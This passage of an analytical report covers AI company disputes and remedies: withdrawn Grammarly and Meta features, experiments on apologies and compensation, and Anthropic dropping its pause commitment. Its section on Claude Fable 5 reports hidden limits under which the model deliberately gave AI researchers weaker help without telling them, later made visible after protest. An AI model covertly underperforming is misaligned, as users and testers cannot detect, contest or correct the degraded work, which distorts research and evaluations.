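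Withdrawing the features was a better remedy for Grammarly's advice than for Meta's pictures. When a customer pasted a suggestion into an essay, Carreyrou's name usually didn't go with it. The customer might still believe that Carreyrou had recommended the change, but other readers wouldn't connect it with him. A picture made from someone's Instagram photos still shows a recognizable person, and anyone who saved it can post it again. Meta's statement did not promise to delete such pictures or tell account holders about them, although Sora's cameo feature had already let people find and remove images of themselves.

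### Why withdrawal was cheap

Both features were recent additions to much larger products. Mehrotra said that a product manager and a couple of engineers had built Expert Review, at a company of about 1,500 people. Customers who lost it still had the grammar checker they had subscribed for. Meta kept the rest of Muse Image, and few people could have come to depend on tagging strangers in the three days it was available. Neither company faced a user revolt like the one that followed the removal of GPT-4o, or had to give up data it wanted, as GitHub would have.

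Withdrawing the features stopped both practices for everyone, which the opt-outs could not do. But the companies gave up little by doing so, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of how either would act if a feature had become popular before its critics found it. A company may even learn that it can launch first and withdraw if enough people complain. Ann Handley, a writer whose name Grammarly used, called this approach "take first, apologize later".

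Neither company made a binding commitment when it withdrew its feature, so both can try again within the law. Mehrotra promised that experts would choose whether to take part in Grammarly's redesigned feature, but Meta made no such promise. Existing law may restrict both companies, but it is unclear how much. In a New York Times passage reproduced in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, Angwin, who wants a federal publicity law, wrote that at least 25 states have laws similar to New York's.

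Courts have only begun to apply these laws to AI. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) reports that a judge let two voice actors pursue publicity claims against a company that sold AI clones of their voices. The decision did not settle whether the company was liable. A court might also treat Meta differently, because Instagram users chose whom to put in a picture, whereas the voice company sold the clones itself. Stan reports that EU law would require labels on AI content from 2 August 2026, but a labelled picture can still show someone who never agreed to appear in it.

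Superhuman withdrew the feature voluntarily, but if Angwin wins the order she has asked for, the company would be legally bound by it when designing any replacement. That makes her lawsuit still worth pursuing.

### After the withdrawals

There is no sign that Superhuman has brought Expert Review back. In October 2026, Grammarly's web page *Free AI Writing Assistance* listed agents for finding citations, grading drafts and predicting readers' reactions, but none that offered advice from named experts. The page may not list everything in the company's products. On 19 November, Superhuman announced that it was extending Go, the platform on which experts can build agents, to all its software (Dotson, 2026, *Superhuman unveils personal AI assistant and expands Go across entire suite*). An agent that a writer chose to build there would be consistent with Mehrotra's promise, even if it did much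 the same job as Expert Review.

The evidence about Meta is more limited. Stan's article of 1 August still listed the Instagram feature as withdrawn, and it is unclear whether Meta has offered anything similar since.

Nobody has published evidence that either dispute had a lasting effect on use. Grammarly claimed 40 million daily users in March, and *Superhuman Expands Its Go AI Assistant Across the Whole Suite* (Faisal, 2026) gives about the same number in November, with annual revenue still around $700 million. These are the company's own figures, and they are rounded, so a loss of several hundred thousand users might not show up in them. They may also be out of date. Times Higher Education named several universities that subscribe to Grammarly but did not report that any had cancelled. Meta has not published figures on how many people opted out or made their accounts private that week.

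Many of the writers were never Grammarly's customers, so a more useful figure would be how many experts have built agents for Go, especially among those who objected in March. Mehrotra said "a number of experts" already had, but he didn't name any. Handley was willing to consider it, and told him she was "genuinely interested" in what Superhuman built next, provided it treated experts as partners.

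## Hidden limits on AI researchers in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic, could give AI researchers deliberately weaker help without their knowledge. Their uncertainty was similar to that of the writers whose names Grammarly used, who could not find out what advice it had attributed to them. Anthropic apologized and promised to make the limits visible within about two days, but it kept the rule behind them.

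### What the system card disclosed

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as more capable than any model the company had made generally available. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic provided it to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems.

For public users, automatic filters sent requests for help with hacking or certain kinds of biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users saw a notice of the switch. Anthropic said these visible filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

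Another limit appeared on page 13 of the 319-page system card, a document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. It covered requests for help building frontier language models, the most advanced models of the kind behind chatbots, such as requests to design AI chips or build the infrastructure that trains large models. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, and the limits would "not be visible to the user", according to the original text quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

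Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). This average doesn't show how heavily the limits would affect people who build models for a living. If the affected organizations each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have reached roughly 30% of their traffic. They probably use Claude more than most customers do, so the real share was presumably lower, though still far above 0.03%.

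### Why researchers objected

Suppose a graduate student asks Fable 5 to fix the code that trains her experimental model. She accepts a weak suggestion, the experiment goes badly, and she concludes that her idea was wrong. She isn't told that the model could have given better advice. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, warned in a post reproduced by WinBuzzer that hidden limits "could silently damage all sorts of work, including some of my own".

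Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics also feared academics could no longer measure the model's abilities reliably. Results from the visible filters show how much refusals can distort a score. The testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions and let Opus 4.8 answer whenever Fable 5 refused. Together the models scored 93.18%, but the score fell to 55.56% when Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Opus 4.8 had therefore correctly answered about 38% of the questions. Vals AI could calculate both scores because it could see the refusals. If the limit had been hidden, testers would have had only one score and could not have separated the model's ability from the effect of Anthropic's policy.

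Secrecy also prevented people from contesting a mistake. A programmer who gets an open refusal can complain or use a competing model, but one who gets a poor answer may assume the problem was too hard. Even researchers whom the limits never affected had reason to doubt the model, since any bad answer might have been deliberate. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, wrote in his Interconnects essay, "I personally cannot trust the best AI model in the world" to work in his field. Some developers already had reason to be suspicious. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, recalls complaints earlier in the year that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and made it worse.

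Other critics objected to the rule itself, and a notice on each refusal would not have answered them. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic had chosen "the opposite of the safe path", because the leading lab would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, thought that concentrating these abilities in a few companies would slow science. Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect said it felt as though Anthropic was starting to "pull the ladder up behind them".

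### Safety or competition

Anthropic's main reason for the rule was safety. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the model might help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's own without comparable safeguards, though the company admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also restrain people willing to break the terms.

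*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson added a national security reason after the protest. The spokesperson said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs on them, and that Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up. This supports restricting chip work for adversaries, but it is a weaker reason to restrict a university in California.

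Howard's objection is harder to answer. If faster AI development is dangerous, a rule that slows Anthropic's competitors but not Anthropic deals with only part of the danger. Anthropic can reply that its own safeguards are better, but then it is judging itself against companies whose success would cost it money. (A public statement criticizing Anthropic in November 2026 made a related charge about its pursuit of self-improving AI.)

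Anthropic's own wording gives critics some support. In the model welfare section of its system card, Anthropic calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards". *Refusals and fallback*, a guide Anthropic wrote for programmers, says that a refusal in this category means the request could help develop "competing AI models". A rule meant only to prevent danger would distinguish between careful and careless developers, whether or not they compete with Anthropic.

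In biology and cybersecurity, where a request from a vaccine researcher can resemble one from a terrorist, Anthropic lets organizations apply for fewer restrictions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) names verification programs for those two fields and none for AI development, where Anthropic could fairly say that it also can't judge a customer's precautions from a single request. A similar program for academics and safety researchers would be good evidence that Anthropic's motive is safety.

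Anthropic's motive may matter less than critics assume. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, considers the rule legitimate even if it is partly competitive, since Anthropic has good reasons not to want others using its best model to build frontier models. He still called the secrecy a serious mistake. On this view, a company may be entitled to refuse a job but shouldn't pretend to do it properly, two issues that were easily confused during the protest.

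### Why Anthropic hid the limits

Anthropic explained the secrecy in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can test a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so the company needs time to make it robust. Anthropic believed it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, catch very few legitimate requests and release the model sooner.

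Under that reasoning, secrecy spared some researchers a wrongful refusal, but it also kept the people whom the limits did catch from knowing about it. Anthropic could instead have delayed the release, or released Fable 5 without this limit until a visible version was ready. The second option would have carried some risk, but Anthropic had said it was unsure how serious that risk was. It also announced the visible version within two days, so the wait might have been short, though perhaps only because it accepted more mistakes.

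### The apology and the visible refusals

On 10 June Anthropic told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized for "not getting the balance right". This meets Kim and colleagues' definition of an apology. Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books had included no apology. The company also identified what it had done wrong, writing that users "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why". Superhuman's apology for Expert Review had been vaguer.

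Anthropic described the secrecy as a poor decision about a technical problem, which is a failure of competence, whereas Ball's phrase "secret sabotage" describes a failure of integrity. Anthropic disclosed the hidden limits itself, which favours its description, because it could have left them out of the system card if it had wanted to deceive everyone. But few customers read a document that long, and those who did still could not tell which of their answers Fable 5 had weakened. Anthropic might have avoided the protest by disclosing less, which is an awkward lesson for other developers.

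Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 now answers requests that the filter catches, and the user learns which model replied. Programmers who use the API get a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have an older model answer automatically.

The graduate student from the earlier example would now know that Fable 5 had not fixed her code. She could ask a colleague or try a competitor's model, and she would not blame her own idea when the advice was at fault. If she were testing Fable 5, she could report the refusals separately. Disclosure protects her from misleading results even if Anthropic never changes its mind about her request, but it does little for a researcher who needs Fable 5's help.

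A researcher can also report a wrongful refusal. Anthropic invites such reports in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and says they help it narrow its filters. The page describes no appeal that would get her a decision on her own case.

In its apology, Anthropic offered nothing to people who had used Fable 5 before the change. It could have tried to identify the answers it had weakened and warn the customers who received them. Lambert notes that the release came with a data-retention requirement, so the company may have had the records. Even a few affected answers could matter if a researcher had based an experiment on them.

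Customers also have to take Anthropic's word that it has no other hidden limits. Anthropic said of the new notices, "You will see this every time it happens", but users can't tell when a notice should have appeared and didn't. Artists were similarly unable to check whether Stability AI kept its promise to leave registered pictures out of its training data. Anthropic's promise isn't binding, though a customer who discovered another secret limit would have a clear statement to cite against the company.

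### Whether wrongful refusals fell

Anthropic kept the restriction and warned that the filter might catch more legitimate requests by mistake. Willison welcomed the new visibility but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals. The visible filters were crude at first. A writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" on 10 June and was switched to Opus 4.8, apparently because of the biology filter. The next day Fable 5 answered the same question normally.

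Within days of the apology, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of an export control directive from the US Department of Commerce, and it restored access on 1 July, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a cybersecurity filter introduced with the return caught more harmless requests during routine programming. AI researchers write a lot of code, so this filter may have caused more refusals for some of them that summer, separately from the rule on frontier models.

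Anthropic's other filters improved. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related switches to a less capable model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, reports fewer cybersecurity false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic has published no comparable before-and-after figure for AI development.

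It has said only that, as of September 2026, false positive rates were lowest in three categories, including frontier model development. This compares the filters with each other at one time, so it doesn't show whether wrongful refusals fell after June. A filter can also have a low false positive rate even when many of its refusals are mistakes. For example, a filter that stopped 300 requests in every million would wrongly stop only 0.015% of all requests, even if half of its refusals were mistakes. Researchers would need to know what share of the refusals in their own field were wrong.

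Anthropic uses the low rate to justify charging for refusals. When the filter for frontier model development stops a request before Fable 5 has written anything, the customer still pays for the text they sent. The company says this deters coordinated attacks on its safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price, a refused request of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments by which Anthropic bills) would cost ten cents. That is a small sum, but Anthropic acknowledges in its guide for programmers that harmless machine learning work can trigger the filter, and customers pay nothing when a cybersecurity request is refused at the same stage. As of late November 2026, the guide still listed both the restriction and the charge.

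### Whether researchers stayed

No public count exists of researchers who stopped using Claude over the hidden limits, or of those who later returned. Simply comparing usage before and after the apology would be useless, because the three-week suspension kept the public from using Fable 5 for most of June. A better comparison would start in July and track the organizations that the original limits affected alongside similar customers in other fields. Only Anthropic has the data to do this.

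Lambert's reaction is the most informative, because he objected strongly and then responded to the remedy. On 11 June he added a note to his essay that credited Anthropic with a quick change, but said the change "does not fully address the trust that has been broken". He had also written that the dispute had motivated his peers who build open models, which researchers can run and modify without Anthropic's permission. Some of them may have worked harder on those models while continuing to pay for Claude.

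Researchers had a practical reason to keep paying for Fable 5. Lambert himself called it "definitely the smartest model available to the general public", and a researcher who avoided it might fall behind colleagues who used it. Most customers also had little reason to leave over a rule they would rarely encounter. Mowshowitz, for example, reported that the frontier-development filter had caused him no trouble.

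## Which remedies restored cooperation

For most of these disputes, including the one over Claude Fable 5, no published figures show whether the people who objected came back. In the table, days run from the first public complaints to the company's announcement of a change. "Untested" means the company has had no known reason to break its promise.

| Group and company | Leverage | Days to reversal | Remedy | Did it last? | Best evidence on cooperation |
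|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists, DeviantArt | Uploads, publicity | Under 1 | No-training label on by default | Yes, still the default in 2026 | Artists who did not use AI published 21% less |
| Artists, Stability AI | Little, since it already had the pictures | No reversal | Opt-out registry | Outsiders cannot check | None; lawsuit continues |
| Creators, OpenAI's Media Manager | Lawsuits, publicity | No reversal | Promised opt-out tool | Never released | None |
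| Volunteers, Stack Exchange | Daily moderation | 58 | Negotiated rules | Moderation rules apparently; data access narrowed after 11 months | Moderators voted 50–0 to return; some users left |
| Designers, Adobe | Subscriptions, publicity | Under 10 | Contract term against generative training | Untested | None |
| Musicians, SoundCloud | Uploads, publicity | Under 7 | Opt-in for some generative training | Untested | None |
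| Programmers, GitHub | Little | No reversal | Opt-out | Still the rule | No count of departures |
| Users, Replika | Subscriptions | 49 | Old version back for earlier users | Unclear | None after the reversal |
| Users, OpenAI's GPT-4o | Subscriptions, publicity | 1 | Old model back for paying users | Six months | Campaign continued |
| Authors, Anthropic | Fixed damages in court | No reversal; settled after a year | $1.5 billion | A court can enforce it | Owners claimed 91.3% of listed books |
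| Studios and performers, OpenAI's Sora | Lawsuits, famous characters | 3 | More control over characters | Until the app closed | Disney licence, never completed |
| Writers, Grammarly | Publicity, threat of lawsuits | 2 | Withdrawal, apology | No sign of a return | "A number of" experts built agents |
| Instagram users, Meta | Publicity, actors' union | 3 | Withdrawal | Yes, as of August 2026 | None |
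| AI researchers, Anthropic | Publicity | 1 | Visible refusals, apology | Yes, but the restriction remains | No count of departures |

### Leverage and the cost of giving in

A group has leverage if it can withhold something a company needs or harm the company. To measure the effect of leverage, it is more useful to compare people within the same dispute than to compare companies, because companies also differ in their products and in the complaints against them.

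In the Anthropic, GitHub and OpenAI cases, the people with more legal or commercial power did better. Anthropic paid only owners who had registered their books in time to seek statutory damages. GitHub's contracts kept business customers' Copilot data out of training, while individual subscribers had to opt out. OpenAI gave API developers much longer notice of GPT-4o's retirement than it gave individual subscribers. These groups also differ in other ways. For example, a developer may have software to rewrite.

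How much a company gave up also matters. Six of the reversals came within three days, and in most of them the company gave up little. DeviantArt kept its image generator, OpenAI kept the Sora model that could generate SpongeBob, and Anthropic kept its restriction on AI research. Superhuman and Meta each lost one feature of a much larger product. Running GPT-4o again used computing power, but OpenAI limited the expense by restoring the model only to paying customers.

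Stack Exchange's moderators and the authors who sued Anthropic won more substantial terms but waited much longer for them. Each group could do expensive damage to the company it opposed and wanted something that company was reluctant to give. The artists wanted payment and control over past training, which would also have been expensive to grant, but in 2022 they could not threaten comparable damage.

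This explanation can become circular, because any concession looks cheap once a company has made it. A fairer test would estimate the cost of a concession beforehand, for instance from how many customers used a feature, and then check which companies made the concession.

### Amends and promises in the laboratory

Companies choose their own remedies, so the cases can't show what a different remedy would have achieved. Experimenters can test this by assigning remedies at random. In *When Talk Is Not Cheap* (Bottom, Gibson and colleagues, 2002), 225 students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each player earned 3.6 points if both cooperated and 0.03 if neither did. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 4 points and the other player earned nothing. More points meant a better chance of winning $10.

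The students' opponent was secretly a computer program. It cooperated for 5 or 15 rounds, defected for several more, then apologized and suggested returning to cooperation. Some students received only this message. For others, the program also offered one or two rounds in which they could take 4 points at its expense, or asked an open question about what they wanted. The researchers later announced that five rounds remained and counted how often the students cooperated in them. A purely selfish player would have defected every time, because no one could retaliate after the last round.

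| What came with the apology | Cooperative choices out of 5 | Cooperated in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 2.16 | 24% |
| One favourable round | 3.50 | 36% |
| Two favourable rounds | 3.32 | 47% |
| "What will it take for you to cooperate again?" | 1.88 | 28% |
| "What can I do to get you to cooperate again?" | 3.85 | 53% |

(The fourth row combines students who asked for something with those who didn't, whom Bottom and colleagues report separately.)

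Even a small sacrifice led to more cooperation than an apology alone, and doubling it made no significant difference. Neither offer repaid what the students had lost, so they probably valued the offers as a sign that the other player was serious. The first open question seems to have failed because it left the injured player to solve the problem. The researchers added the second wording later, with 40 new students, so students weren't randomly assigned to one wording or the other. Every student also received an apology, so the experiment can't show whether apologizing was better than saying nothing.

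*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) included people who received no apology. In each of seven rounds, its 262 participants could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each round after that. Half the participants also received false promises of $12 before the first two rounds. Before the third round, the partner sent an apology, a promise to return $9 every time, both or neither.

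Among participants who had not received the false promises, a new promise made them 58 percentage points more likely to pass the money in round three. An apology alone added 6 points, which was not statistically significant. By round six the effect of a promise had shrunk to 7 points, also not significant, because the partner's behaviour had persuaded most participants without a promise to pass the money too.

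Lying did more lasting damage. It made participants an estimated 37 points less likely to pass in the long run, despite the partner's later good behaviour. It also reduced the initial benefit of a new promise by 51 points, leaving almost none. The apology may have done badly partly because it contained no explanation or offer to repay. The researchers also ran the two apology-only groups later, which weakens the comparison.

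### Apology and denial

Kim and colleagues compared apologies with denials, using the video of the job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. In their first main study, 200 students rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to hire her. When the accusation concerned her competence, she scored 4.56 after an apology and 4.22 after a denial. When it concerned her integrity, she scored 3.57 after an apology and 4.45 after a denial.

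The second study, with 444 students, added an official ruling on her guilt. When the ruling confirmed that she had filed the false return deliberately, students were more willing to hire her if she had apologized (4.07) than if she had denied it (2.82). But they rated her integrity almost equally low in both cases.

These results suggest that a company accused of dishonesty may do better with a denial than an apology, although Fuoli et al. note that research on crisis communication has generally treated an apology as the best way to restore a company's image. This holds only if the facts support the denial or never come out. A false denial is riskier for a company than for a job applicant because courts can force companies to hand over documents.

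### Uber's coupons

The largest test was a 2017 field experiment on 1.5 million Uber riders, reported in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019). Uber had found that riders whose trips ran very late went on to spend 5–10% less than similar riders who arrived on time. An hour after an unusually late trip, typically at least 10 to 15 minutes behind the estimate, Uber sent each rider a $5 coupon, one of three apologies, both, or nothing.

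The coupon alone raised spending over the next week by about 1.5%, after subtracting its cost, and adding an apology did not increase that gain. If the estimates are comparable, the coupon recovered roughly 15–30% of the spending that Uber lost after a very late ride. Apologies alone had no significant effect in the first week, and 84 days later they had slightly reduced spending.

Three of the four researchers worked for Uber at the time, though their contract ruled out prior review of the paper. The emails were also weak apologies. The word "sorry" does not appear in the wording that the researchers reprint, and one version includes the phrase "we missed the mark", which Meta also used later. Riders opened only about 30% of the messages, so a sincere apology that people read might do better.

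Halperin and colleagues cite a similar experiment at the ride-sharing company Via, which also found that coupons helped and apologies alone did not. But in another study they cite, of an auction website, an apology worked better than money at improving a customer's rating of the seller. The seller had offered the money in return for changing the rating, so customers may have seen it as a bribe.

### Recent experiments on AI and apologies

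Newer studies mostly examine who or what delivers an apology. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 participants compared apologies from chatbots and generally preferred those that explained the error. *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* (2025) is closer to the disputes in the table because its 464 participants judged companies' apologies in a crisis. The study varied the apologies' tone and whether they were attributed to an AI or a human, but it did not test payments or reversals.

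In *From Apology to Action* (2026), AI models played a repeated dilemma. Some apologized and then cooperated, while others apologized and kept defecting. In a second experiment, with 120 trials for each of four models, they could give up points to attach compensation. The experiments address whether an AI agent's apology predicts what it will do next, which is a different question from whether an illustrator will return to DeviantArt.

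### Apologies without amends

The laboratory and Uber results support the claim that an apology alone does little. The cases can't test it cleanly, because every company that apologized also changed something. Stack Exchange came closest to only apologizing in June 2023, when a vice president apologized for the wording of an announcement and the company agreed to resume the data dump. The strikers stayed out until August, when they had terms on moderation. SAG-AFTRA praised Meta for withdrawing its feature, although Meta hadn't apologized.

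After Superhuman apologized, withdrew the feature and promised to let experts choose whether to take part, Ann Handley, a writer whose name Grammarly had used, said she was interested in the company's next product. The apology may therefore be a counterexample, but it may not have been what interested her.

Legal risk could also explain the pattern. Anthropic apologized to AI researchers, who had not sued it, but not to authors, who had. If companies mostly apologize when admitting fault carries little legal risk, apologies will appear in disputes that were easier to settle anyway.

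Adobe's case doesn't fit Kim and colleagues' finding that denials work well against accusations of dishonesty. Adobe denied training Firefly on customers' work, but protests continued, and it then promised to put the denial in its contract. The students in the study could only rate a job applicant, whereas Adobe's customers could demand a guarantee.

An apology can also hurt a company by revealing a problem people hadn't noticed. CMM's *Are Apologies for a Service Failure Always the Best Policy?* (2026) reports five experiments in which apologies to unaware customers reduced their trust and repeat business. This gives Superhuman a commercial reason not to tell writers how often it used their names, and Anthropic a reason not to identify answers it secretly weakened. The people affected would still benefit from knowing, even if they trusted the company less.

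### Payment

Experiments support payment more strongly than any other remedy, but only one company in the table paid the people who complained. Copyright owners claimed most of the books in Anthropic's settlement, but filing a claim is weak evidence of cooperation, since it doesn't oblige them to license another book.

The auction study may be more relevant to Anthropic's settlement than Uber's coupons are, because Uber gave riders $5 without asking for anything, while Anthropic paid authors to end a lawsuit. Authors may reasonably see the money as payment for dropping their claims instead of a sign of goodwill. Disney's agreement with OpenAI would have been a better test, because Disney would have kept supplying characters in exchange for a financial stake, but the companies never completed the deal.

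Payment might have helped authors who had lost sales, but some other groups generally did not ask for money. GPT-4o's supporters rarely sought compensation, which would not have given ChatGPT users the old model back. Stack Exchange's strikers wanted control over moderation and free access to data.

Bottom and colleagues' finding that small amends worked as well as large ones also needs care, because their students had lost only a slightly better chance of winning $10. Many authors who objected to the settlement thought $3,000 was too little for a pirated book, and a token payment would probably have insulted them. Companies may do better to ask people what would help and accept responsibility for providing it. Stack Exchange did something like this when it negotiated with the strikers' elected representatives.

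### Speed

There is little evidence that reversing a decision sooner restores more cooperation. DeviantArt changed its default in under 12 hours, yet artists who did not use AI still published less there. One day after removing GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to restore it, but users campaigned for months. Stack Exchange took 58 days to reach an agreement, and all the moderators who voted on it chose to return.

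The quick withdrawals at Grammarly and Meta fit the claim better, since neither dispute seems to have had a lasting effect on use. But the low stakes could explain both why the companies acted quickly and why the effects were mild.

None of the four main experiments shows how delay affects a remedy, because none varied it. Uber sent all its messages an hour after the trip, and the laboratory partners apologized at fixed points in the game. A proper test would offer the same remedy after different delays.

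A quick reversal still limits the damage. Meta's feature produced pictures for three days, while Expert Review put writers' names on advice for seven months. If Luka had restored Replika's old version after a week, users would have had six fewer weeks of rejection by companions they loved, whether or not they trusted the company more afterwards.

### Negotiated rules and announcements

Negotiated rules seem to last longer than announcements, with important exceptions. Stack Exchange apparently kept the moderation rules that volunteers could enforce by a vote, but narrowed the data dump access it had promised only in a public statement. Anthropic made its settlement payments under a court's supervision. OpenAI announced Media Manager and revenue sharing for Sora without negotiating enforceable terms, and there is no public record that it delivered either.

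DeviantArt's default, which asks outside developers not to train on members' work, is the clearest exception. The company adopted it without an agreement and still had it in 2026, perhaps because it requires very little of DeviantArt. Negotiation also gave performers only limited protection. OpenAI loosened its likeness rules five months after its joint statement with SAG-AFTRA.

Companies may also agree to binding terms only when they already expect to keep them. That would make negotiated rules last longer even if the negotiation changed nothing. Comparing the two promises at Stack Exchange only partly solves this problem, because the company had more to gain from breaking one than the other.

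People can perceive a rule differently from an announcement even before they know whether the rule will last. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi cite research in which apologies seemed more sincere when they mentioned changes in procedure. But Schweitzer and colleagues cite an experiment in which binding contracts hindered trust, because people credited the contract for their partner's good behaviour. A moderator might therefore return to work because of the rules and still distrust Stack Exchange. The rules may be enough for someone who mainly wants to prevent another secret order.

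### Second breaches

Schweitzer and colleagues suggested that a second breach might harm trust far more than the first, but they did not test this. Their results on lying give some support, since participants who had already received false promises largely ignored a new promise. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarizes similar results from research on human–robot interaction. Apologies, explanations and promises lost their effect as failures accumulated, and a robot that broke a promise lost more trust than one that had used a simpler repair.

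The best field evidence comes from an experiment by Halperin and colleagues on Uber riders. After a second late trip, a second apology with a coupon had no significant effect. After a third late trip, riders who received a third apology with a coupon spent less than those who had received only two. Halperin and colleagues think riders took each apology as a promise to improve. The experiment shows that repeating the remedy can backfire, but it doesn't compare the harm from a third late trip with the harm from the first.

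Stack Exchange offers mixed evidence that earlier breaches of trust make later ones worse. Contributors traced the 2023 strike to the dismissal of a moderator in 2019, so the earlier breach probably did worsen the later one. But when the company restricted its data dump in 2024, volunteers criticized the decision and copied the files elsewhere without striking again. By then, some of the angriest contributors had left, and there was less new material to moderate. A later breach can therefore destroy more trust even if it causes a smaller protest.

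The campaign for GPT-4o peaked when OpenAI withdrew the model a second time. Advance notice had given users a date to organize around, but their greater anger didn't get OpenAI to restore the model.

A company may also lose trust because of another company's failure. *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) reports that one AI failure can reduce trust in other AI systems. If the same applies to how companies obtain their data, Adobe's customers may have read its broad licence as a plan to train on their work partly because other developers had already trained on artists' pictures without asking. A company's own record would then understate how many breaches its customers had experienced.

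### From games and taxi rides to livelihoods

These experiments apply best to disputes in which both sides want to continue a regular exchange. A Replika subscriber resembles an Uber rider in being free to leave, though losing a companion hurts far more than arriving late. Stack Exchange's volunteers resemble the students who played the prisoner's dilemma, because they and the company both gained from cooperation and either could withdraw it.

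Illustrators had never agreed to supply Stability AI with pictures, so there was no earlier cooperation to restore. The same was true of many authors whose books Anthropic downloaded. A remedy that persuades someone to use Uber again may do nothing for a person who never wanted to be involved.

The type of harm also differs. Uber riders could blame traffic for a late trip, and Halperin and colleagues found apologies least effective after moderate delays, when Uber seemed most at fault. AI companies usually can't blame outside events for a policy they chose, although Luka could point to an Italian regulator. Rhodes and colleagues classify insensitivity to a community as a violation of integrity, for which apologies are less effective. Artists who believe a company deliberately took their work are therefore likely to respond worse to an apology than Uber's riders did.

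In the games, players also saw what their partner did in every round. Participants in the trust game learned how much their partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept their money. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this makes trust easier to recover than if people left and stopped watching. AI researchers can see Anthropic's new refusal notices. But an illustrator can't see whether Stability AI has removed her drawing from its training data, so consistent good behaviour there can't rebuild her trust.

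Above all, the losses in the experiments ended quickly. Participants received a coupon or a favourable round of a game after the harm was over, whereas an author may face competition from AI for the rest of her career. Bottom and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes in their study were small and say that testing more serious breaches would strain research ethics. Larger payments alone would not remove this difference, because an author's decision to cooperate also depends on whether she expects to keep earning a living from writing.

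Companies could run better tests without harming anyone further. GitHub could randomly offer some Copilot users a discount for opting in to training and others only an explanation, then publish how many in each group agreed and how many stayed. Anthropic could do the same with credits for customers whose legitimate requests it had wrongly refused. These tests would directly measure cooperation with an AI company but still leave out the artists and authors who were never its customers.

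## How affected groups can hold AI companies to account

Most of the companies in these disputes changed course voluntarily, and a company can usually withdraw a remedy it granted voluntarily. Companies can also drop detailed promises they have published, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with a safety promise it had kept for more than two years.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic listed the safeguards it would need before building or releasing more dangerous models. It committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the version of 24 February 2026 and turned some stricter safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from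 theft by foreign governments, into industry-wide recommendations.

Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model was dangerous enough to trigger the stricter rules. It added that governments had been slow to act and that one company might not be able to implement some of the safeguards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

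Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and agreed to publish regular reports on risk. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the reports, which need review by outside experts only in narrow circumstances.

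The old promise to pause was also weaker than it looked, because from the second version onward a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that many people still thought the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word.

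Nobody outside Anthropic could make it keep the commitment. A California law passed in 2025 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publicly justify any major change within 30 days, but it doesn't stop them from weakening their promises. Anthropic uses a separate document to comply. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between February and July.

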